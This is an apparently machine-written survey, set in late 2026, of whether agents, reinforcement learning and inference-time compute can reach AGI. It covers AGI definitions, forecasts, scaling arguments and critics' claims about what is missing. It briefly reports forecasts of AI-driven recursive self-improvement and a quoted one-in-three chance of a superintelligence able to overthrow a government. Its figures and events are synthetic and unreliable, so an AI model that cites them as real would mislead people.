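# Whether agents and inference-time compute are enough for AGI, and how to judge new models against forecasts

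## What it would mean for current methods to be enough for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the intellectual work people do. Definitions differ over how much of that work the system must cover and how well it must do it. Developers now hope to turn large language models into AGI. These are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and can also work with images and computer code. For several years developers improved them mainly by training bigger models on more data. More recently they have also relied on letting a model compute for longer before it answers and running it as an agent that works through a task over many steps. Forecasters disagree about whether these methods can lead to AGI or whether it requires some further discovery.

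In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference-time compute (also called test-time compute) and agent scaffolding (the software around the model). In March 2025 he predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he reported that so far they had.

### How a current system works

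In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer cuts text into short pieces called tokens, and the model, given a run of tokens, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that follows, its error is −log p, which is close to zero for a confident right guess and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to reduce the average error. The exponential of that average is the perplexity. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, OpenAI shared in November 2026 how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and proposed the figure as a gauge for pacing the industry. To predict the next line of a proof or a program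 well, a model must absorb a good deal about proofs and programs, and later training draws on that, even though pretraining does not reward correct answers as such.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. A verifier is any procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a test suite for a program, a proof checker for a theorem, or sometimes a second model. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a maths problem and four reach the right answer. In one common version of the method, the training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, then makes the steps in the above-average attempts more probable and the steps in the others less probable. Over many problems, this strengthens patterns such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end, even though no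 one wrote those patterns down. The method works best where checking is easy and reliable, as it is for a program with tests, and less well for something like a business strategy, which may take years to evaluate.

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses on a task after training, when its parameters normally stay fixed. The model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, attempting the same problem many times while a verifier picks the best attempt, or working for hours. A developer pays for training once per model, but extra inference costs money on every task. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a growing role for learning at this stage, when someone is using the model. Such learning lasts only while the information stays in the model's input, so a system that should remember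 something next week needs somewhere to store it.

In the same textbook's definition, an agent performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. An engineer can build one from a language model by adding a harness, which is ordinary code around the model. The harness assembles the model's input, processes its output, calls tools and tracks the state of the task. It also repeats the loop of reasoning, acting and observing, so no person has to steer each step.

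Suppose an online shop's software charges tax on the full price when customers use a discount code. A programmer gives the agent the complaint and access to the code. The model first requests a search of the code for the tax calculation. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then writes a small test with a discounted order and requests a run. The test fails, which confirms the fault. Next, the model changes the calculation so that the discount comes off first. The new test passes, but an older one for gift cards now fails, so the model revises its change and runs all the tests again. Once they all pass, the model reports that it has finished and the harness ends the loop.

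In this example, the model learned the programming language in pretraining, and reinforcement learning on similar tasks made it likely to write a test before changing the code. Every pass through the loop used inference-time compute. A better harness might have done more with the same model, for instance by running five copies on the fault and keeping the best fix. The tests are the weak point, because if none of them covers an order with both a discount and a gift card, the agent can finish with a fault still in the code.

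According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter that week, the leading models in late November 2026 were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Astra 6.2) and Sol 6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 family, which includes Neon and Carbon. None of them leads at everything. One user quoted there found that Neon solved problems that Fable 5.2 had failed to solve, while the journalist Kelsey Piper preferred the Gemini models for running and explaining experiments and Astra for writing. These are individual impressions, and two more systematic measures will come up often. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of time horizons, based on software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from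 the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

### Definitions of AGI, and the dates they give

Neither measure has an agreed level at which AGI begins, so forecasters have had to write definitions of their own. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has questions on two milestones. The lower one is "weakly general AI". In its original wording, under the title Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

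- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human by conversation, at the standard of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
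- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Some of the detailed requirements have little to do with ability. For example, the SAT condition requires fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which a developer that trains on much of the web can hardly guarantee.

The higher Metaculus milestone is the "first general AI system". Its criteria, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. They also include general robotic capabilities, so a system that could do every desk job but could not control a robot would not qualify.

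The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at forecasting) about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard does not require robotics. The system must outperform these professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and inference must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The cost limit matters a good deal for methods that improve performance by using more computation. A system that matched an excellent lawyer by making a thousand attempts at every contract might meet the skill requirement but exceed the cost limit.

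The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sets a higher standard of skill. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's 10 November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), describes this as AI that can automate all white-collar work. No single human meets a standard of this kind, which Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes as a comparison with a large collection of top experts combined.

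| Milestone | Who forecast it, and when | Central forecast | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, late October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, late October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| AGI at the 90th-percentile professional standard | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
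| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | varies by forecaster |

These rows differ in who made the forecast and when, as well as in the milestone. The two Metaculus rows are the most directly comparable because both forecasts come from the same site on the same day. There, the stronger definition adds three years and two months. The early end of the first range had already passed. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists but hasn't been recognized, since the question resolves to the date when such a system was first publicly described, or some predictions may be stale. The gap was much larger in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The project believes most experts have not thought much about the matter,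 and the 69-year gap probably reflects unsettled opinions as much as different milestones.

The forecasts in the bottom two rows differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. Definitions can't explain the gap, because TED-AI requires more skill, yet Lifland and colleagues give it about an even chance before 2028, while the institute's median expert gives the lower bar only a 25% chance by 2039. The institute's conditions on cost and commercial release might account for a few years of the gap, and so might timing. The experts answered in spring, whereas Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

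Loose or missing definitions also make it hard to judge whether AGI has arrived. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report gave no definition by which anyone could grade this prediction. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but people still disagree about what meets that definition. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, already did. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied that the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

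Even one forecaster's record can be hard to interpret because definitions of AGI differ. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 in response to a Metaculus question. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) counts this as a forecast of AGI, but says the question might resolve before TED-AI arrives. At the time, Kokotajlo took the question to be about something like TED-AI.

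### Three senses of "enough"

Suppose everyone settled on TED-AI. The claim that current methods are enough to reach it could still mean at least three things.

The strongest version of the claim is that today's models, such as Astra 6.2 or Fable 5.2, would do what top experts do if they had more inference-time compute and better harnesses, without anyone training a new model. Researchers can test this fairly directly by holding the model fixed while they vary the compute and the harness. If performance levels off well short of the target, or if the cost rises faster than the results improve, the claim fails for that model.

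A weaker version is that the same methods are enough if developers scale them further in the next models, with larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning on more and longer tasks, and then more computation when the models are in use. Someone can believe this and also think that no amount of extra computation at inference time would turn Fable 5.2 into an AGI. The relevant evidence is the trend across generations of models and any ability that fails to improve along that trend. The AI Futures Project lists common candidates for such a missing ability: common sense, truly original thinking, and continual learning, meaning that a system keeps learning from its experience after training.

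Lastly, current methods might be enough to automate the research that finds whatever is missing, even if they don't produce AGI themselves. The AI Futures Project's model describes this route in stages. The first is an automated coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding, which would speed up experiments. People's remaining contribution would be "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. An AI that also matches the best human researcher in taste is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and the company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. SARs would then do all the research, including the search for a workable form of continual learning, for example.

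This last version holds only if current methods produce a SAR and SARs then find the missing pieces with the computing power available. The second step can fail even if the first succeeds, because good ideas may become harder to find and automated researchers still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. In the project's simulations, outcomes range from reaching superintelligence within months of the first SAR to an acceleration that fades until more computing power arrives. The project describes its model's step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else as very rough.

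Developers have begun to describe their present systems in terms of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The Random Archivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". The newsletter also reports that OpenAI rated Astra 6.2 "High" in AI self-improvement on OpenAI's own scale. Both are statements by companies about their own products.

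Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing up these versions. A critic who says that language models cannot learn on the job is denying that today's models are enough, and perhaps that scaling is. A forecaster who expects AGI within a few years because AI will soon do AI research can agree with that critic. Kokotajlo comes close to holding both views. In the *AI Futures Model* he is dismissive of most talk about limits, but he says two seem especially plausible, continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example). His forecast timelines were still among the shorter ones.

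Dates cause the same confusion. In his November 2026 post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people who give "timelines" may mean the time until AI has some particular ability, until AI research no longer needs humans, or until the physical world visibly changes. These could be years apart. When two forecasters name the same milestone, the gap between them can be small. Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, while Mowshowitz puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under".

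## The case that current methods are enough

People who expect AGI from current methods seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but their essays, lectures and interviews have most of it in common. It comes down to five claims:

1. Models have improved steadily as developers have spent more computation on them, and there is no sign that this will stop soon.
2. Reinforcement learning works wherever a verifier can check success.
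3. Agents turn skills that a model applies for minutes into work that lasts hours or days.
4. Models now do things that many people said language models could not do.
5. AI that does AI research can find whatever is still missing.

Which of these the conclusion needs depends on what someone means by "enough".

| Claim | Today's models are enough | Scaling the same methods is enough | Automating AI research is enough |
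|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computation | Needed, at inference time | Needed | Needed until AI can do the research |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Not needed, since training is over | Needed, and must carry over to work that is hard to check | Needed for AI research only |
| 3. Agents | Needed | Needed | Needed for AI research only |
| 4. Past surprises | Supporting evidence | Supporting evidence | Supporting evidence |
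| 5. AI doing AI research | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Claim 4 describes a track record, which is a reason to doubt anyone who declares the next ability out of reach, but the conclusion could be true without it. The last column requires the least of current methods, since they would have to master only one profession, and many of the boldest forecasts rely on it. Few people defend the view that today's models are enough. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed by September 2026 that AGI was already here, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called this premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

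### The evidence for each claim, and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his basic view of scaling has not changed since 2017. In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he listed the same seven ingredients as before, including the amount of computation, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working as models grow. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped to invent a training method behind modern chatbots, told a Toronto audience in November that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but that he saw "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Critics answer that each further gain takes more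 resources than the last, and Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite published scaling laws as evidence of diminishing returns.

The claim about reinforcement learning is strong for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to Amodei that models are not general if they need a verifier to learn a skill. Amodei replied that models already generalise well beyond the tasks they trained on, and that even if they didn't, AI would still master every task that can be checked. Mowshowitz adds that many jobs that no one can check as a whole consist largely of checkable parts.

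Some evidence suggests that models' abilities do not generalise easily to matters of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

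The usual evidence for agents is METR's time horizon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May that it had grown from about 30 seconds with GPT-3.5 to roughly twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). But reliability is a problem, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, if the attempts are independent. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) points out that agents that look strong on a single attempt at τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, can do very badly when they have to succeed repeatedly.

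Clark's own change of mind illustrates the claim about past surprises. At the beginning of 2026 he thought AI systems had not yet shown creativity "in a transformative and major way". By 12 October, in *Import AI 476* (2026), he saw a "tremendous advancement" in creative-seeming mathematics. He was also impressed by a result on a new test of visual common sense from the startups Elorian and Scale AI. The test asks about things a picture or video implies but does not show, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Clark finds Astra's score impressive because many researchers had assumed that a system would need an explicit model of two- or three-dimensional space to do such tasks at all.

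A forty-point gap can support the sceptics equally well. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that AI systems were "nowhere near" inventing something like general relativity, however many mathematical problems they solved. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him and agrees. Hassabis spoke before the autumn's results in mathematics, so his remark is weaker evidence about December's models than about January's.

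The case depends most on the claim that AI can do the remaining research. In his May essay, Clark described most AI research as "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as scaling up experiments, debugging and adjusting parameters. He cited an internal Anthropic test in which a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and by April 2026 the figure was 52 times. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But Clark acknowledged that AI had not yet produced a new paradigm comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

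Research taste was therefore the main open question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested its experimental side with eight open-ended AI research problems. The tested model designed each experiment, a separate coding agent (the same for every model) ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The model could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it needed 2.3 times less experimental computation than the experts to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true lead could be slight.

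Sherburn estimates that this multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, he found no acceleration in the quality of the final result, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Models seem to be reaching good answers much faster without improving on them much afterwards. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can run the middle part of a research project, but the experiments were relatively quick and their results easy to check, and the models did not have to choose a problem worth solving or train a successor, as Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) notes.

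Christiano argues by analogy with mathematics. He believes AI produced more mathematical progress in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" and that its experiments depend more on scarce computing power. These differences are important because a proof needs no experiment and a computer can check it. But AI companies are putting far more money and attention into automating their own research than anyone put into automating mathematics.

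### Liao and colleagues on systems of many agents

In a paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Liao and colleagues argue that a system of many specialised agents can reach AGI, but they reject the usual claim that scaling up a single model will. Their argument is mathematical, and they ran no experiments.

They assume that the world's tasks fall into K kinds, such as repairing code or translating contracts. Describing an input in full takes D numbers, but inputs of the same kind vary in far fewer ways, so they lie on a surface (a manifold) of much smaller dimension d. Each kind has its own rule connecting inputs to right answers and its own best parameters.

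From this they derive a cost of generality, which they call the Average Trap. A single model has to use one set of parameters, θ, for everything. Let θₖ be the best parameters for task k and αₖ the share of all tasks that are of that kind, and let Hₖ measure how sharply errors rise as the parameters move away from θₖ. The single model's extra error is then approximately

½ Σₖ αₖ (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ).

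In a simple example, a model has one parameter and two equally common tasks. The parameter's best value is 0 for one task and 2 for the other, and Hₖ is 1 for both. The best compromise is 1, which leaves an extra error of 0.5. The extra error would disappear only if the two best values were the same.

They also compare how much data each design needs. With N training examples, the error of a single model that has to cover the whole space shrinks like N^(−1/D). For a system that sends every input to the right specialist, it shrinks like K·N^(−1/d), where d is now the largest dimension among the kinds. Halving the error takes 2^D times as much data for the single model and 2^d times as much for the specialists. If D were 20 and d were 4, the single model would need about a million times as much data, and the specialists would need 16 times as much.

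A real router (the part that chooses a specialist) makes more mistakes when there are more agents to choose from. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of agents, between too little specialisation and too much confusion. Their printed formula does not quite give this result, because with d fixed, both of its terms grow as the number of agents rises, so fewer agents would always be better. Their conclusion also requires that dividing the work more finely makes each piece simpler.

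Lastly, they let agents pass work to one another in a network without loops. The total error then depends on how much each agent's mistake affects the final result. They recommend critics at the end of long chains and votes or checks before critical decisions, and they blame poor network design for the failures of existing multi-agent systems.

The mathematics favours the specialists largely because Liao and colleagues assume that they start with a good router and a description of the surface on which their own tasks lie, while the single model has to learn as if the space had no such structure. A large network might discover the structure in training. It might even contain its own router, as mixture-of-experts models do when they send each input to a few specialised parts of the network, and Liao and colleagues accept that these models fit their analysis. The Average Trap also requires that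 no single set of parameters is best for every task, which is doubtful for a very large network. The specialists' advantage also shrinks as tasks share more structure, and reaches zero when they overlap completely.

The agents in the paper have separate parameters, but a team of five copies of Fable 5.2 with different instructions shares one set, so all five lose whatever performance one copy loses to the Average Trap. The paper is better read as a research proposal than as evidence that current agent products lead to AGI. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* reports that multi-agent systems can beat single agents on tasks that need a broad search, but that they also introduce coordination failures. Liao and colleagues claim "superior generalization and efficiency" in the abstract in the conference listing, but "exponentially superior" in the paper itself.

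### Who holds the view, and what they predict

Legg's forecast is the oldest. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, and he was still comfortable with that figure in September 2026. In November he raised it to 65%, Inc. Russia reports, during a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, not all of which had been independently checked.

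Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is a modest milestone, a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which includes feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His test is still demanding, because a system must pass a broad set of these tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weakness after months of trying. He has long expected the ability to come from training on enormous amounts of data, which puts him closest to the view that scaling the same methods is enough.

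Hassabis also expects to reach AGI by building on current methods, though in April he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. In May he expected AGI around 2030, which Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October he moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with agents. Amodei gives a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

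Clark's forecast is about automated research. In May he gave a 30% chance that an AI would train a more powerful successor with no human involved by 2027, and about a 60% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028. In October, citing TasteVal and the mathematics, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, "whereas before I thought it was more likely in 2028" (quoted in NDTV, *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*, 2026).

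OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, backed by hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Que.es' *Anthropic avisa* (2026). OpenAI says it has met the first goal with a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction. By August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, The Random Archivist reports. This figure measures how long the agents ran, which may be very different from how much useful research they did.

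In early December, Altman said that AI progress would accelerate again in 2027 and that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe. He was on stage with the head of Amazon Web Services at an event where the two companies announced joint products (Business Standard, 2026). He gave no probability and didn't define his terms, so nobody can grade the prediction.

Altman, Amodei, Clark, Hassabis and Legg all work for companies that gain customers and investors if people believe their forecasts. They also see unreleased models and internal results, so their forecasts deserve some weight, but outsiders can rarely tell how much of their confidence comes from that information. A company's spending can be a better guide. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic invests more cautiously than Amodei's words suggest, though he adds that overspending could ruin a company growing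 tenfold a year even if the forecast were roughly right.

Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself, and he wants the company to slow down, so a commercial motive poorly explains his position. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces his November lectures, in which he predicts much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He told Patel that there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also told Patel there was "a reasonable chance that in a year" AI systems would be much better than humans at almost everything, a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

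Patel largely accepts this conclusion while doubting today's models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, but he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn. When he brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they differed less than he had expected. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put the chance at around 20%.

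## The case that something is missing or that progress will be slow

Some people who doubt the case for current methods think an ingredient is missing that more computation will not supply. Others think current methods may well reach AGI, but slowly, because costs rise, real work is hard to automate and institutions are slow to adapt. If an ingredient is missing, some ability should stay poor however much developers spend. If progress is only slow, most abilities should keep improving, but each gain should cost more than the last and take years to show up in the economy.

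### What might be missing

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models lack a world model, meaning a way to predict how a given action would change a situation. He left Meta to build world models at his own startup, AMI, and was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling towards a tree. A model that has to predict every pixel of the next second wastes effort on leaves whose movements no one could predict. In LeCun's alternative, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), an encoder turns the present scene x and the later scene y into short lists of numbers, s(x) and s(y). A predictor P then estimates s(y) from s(x) and the action a, and training reduces the error

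‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖².

The encoder can therefore ignore the leaves and keep the ball. Developers have to add another condition, because the encoder could otherwise bring the error to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, and it would learn nothing. To plan, the system tries many action sequences in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) reports that LeCun argued for this design over pixel prediction at a computer vision conference in September.

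Yann LeCun bases his argument that text cannot supply a world model on a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* on 30 November. Almost all publicly available text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or up to about 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. So a small child has already seen as much data as the largest models have read, and developers can't simply get more text.

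LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Most of the visual data he counts repeats what the eye saw an instant before, and children born blind develop normal intelligence without any of it. Leading models also train on images, so few developers are relying on text alone.

LeCun's comparison of skills is harder to dismiss. On 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he pointed out that there was still no "level-5" autonomous driving (driving anywhere a person could, with no human ready to take over). Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of driving data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one reply that the teenager has had 17 years of training and another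 that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The first reply tends to support LeCun, since he thinks those years produce the world model.

Definitions of AGI such as TED-AI don't include driving, so under them the example matters only if intellectual work depends on the same physical understanding. Tom Zahavy, a Google researcher, thinks it does. According to IT之家, he says in a paper that AI needs to gain physical intuition by running simulations with a virtual body before it derives formulas or writes code.

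François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten million games to learn and the other five hundred, the second is far more intelligent by this definition. Scaling may give a system more skills without making it better at acquiring new ones. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his 2024 remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models. But in December 2024, Chollet wrote that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. His objection therefore applies more to bigger pretraining runs than to models that reason at length.

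*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, estimates that people learn the strategy game *StarCraft II* more than 2,500 times faster than DeepMind's program AlphaStar did. AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league, even after learning from records of human games. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice. The essay adds that this gap matters most when circumstances change. Some top players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred people it kept meeting had learned its weaknesses, while it learned nothing about them.

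AlphaStar is an old and unusually bad example of slow learning, because it began with no general knowledge. A language model can often pick up an unfamiliar format or rule from a few examples in its input. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the optimists' reply that a developer pays for slow learning during training only once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the model's learning speed within a session matters most, and that has been improving.

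Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects to starting from a language model. He told Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen. Throughout its life, an animal acts, sees from the result whether it was right, and adjusts. Reinforcement learning with a verifier gives a language model some such experience, but only on tasks its developer chose, and the learning stops when the model is released. Mowshowitz reports that when Patel put Sutton's view to Amodei, Amodei answered that the puzzle probably doesn't matter. Amodei expects learning within the model's input to end up somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning.

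Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, names memory and continual learning as missing pieces. A model's input works like short-term memory, and its parameters hold a blurred recollection of its training data, but nothing from the input is stored in the parameters while people use the model. In October 2025, Patel titled his interview with Karpathy "AGI is still a decade away", with a subtitle that described the problems as "tractable" but difficult.

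Developers can't keep training a model while it is in use, because of catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads each piece of knowledge over many parameters, so changing them to store something new damages the knowledge they already store. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately and the neocortex absorbs them gradually. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and Amodei has said it may be less difficult than it seems.

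Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI still lacks reliability and the symbolic structure that he believes reliability requires. A program that multiplies by applying a rule to variables works for any two numbers, but a neural network trained on examples can be accurate on numbers like those it has seen and then fail on longer ones. Training on more examples extends the range it can handle, but it still fails beyond that range. Marcus therefore wants hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols. Case and Danger offer some support in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their purely symbolic puzzle solver costs a tiny fraction of a cent per task, and they report that combining it with a neural system works better than using either alone.

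Agents already partly fit Marcus's view, because they write and run programs and check proofs with software that follows explicit rules. He has said since 2025 that such systems vindicate him. If he is right about that, his argument counts against scaling up a bare language model, but hardly against an agent in a good harness.

| Who | Date of statement | Missing ingredient | What would count against the view |
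|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | November 2026 | World model and planning | A language model, developed further by current methods, learns household chores on an unfamiliar robot in a few hours |
| Chollet | 2024 | Efficient acquisition of new skills | A model masters new kinds of game with as little practice as a person |
| Sutton | September 2025 | Learning from experience | Agents that start from a language model stay ahead of agents that start from nothing, however much experience both get |
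| Karpathy | October 2025 | Memory and continual learning | An agent with fixed parameters improves over six months in a job as much as a new employee |
| Marcus | 2026 | Reliability and symbolic structure | A model with no code or proof checker to call on applies a new rule correctly in cases far from its training |

Some of these tests may come soon. Erdil, the more cautious of the two guests in Patel's November debate, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Such results would count against LeCun's and Chollet's views only if the systems contained no new ingredient. Outsiders may not be able to tell, because companies rarely publish how their best models work.

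### Patel's argument, and why he changed his date

Patel has argued longer and more publicly than almost anyone that models don't learn on the job. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A new human editor also starts out mediocre, but after six months of corrections she knows which jokes Patel keeps and how long he lets a silence run, much of which she could not have learned from written instructions. A model given the same corrections starts the next project much as it started the first.

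Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew another argument from developers' own behaviour. They were paying a whole supply chain of companies to build environments in which models practise using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if a system that learns as people do were close, because the system would pick up such skills at work. Mowshowitz answers that developers train this way because it works and learning on the fly doesn't yet, which explains the spending but also grants Patel's premise.

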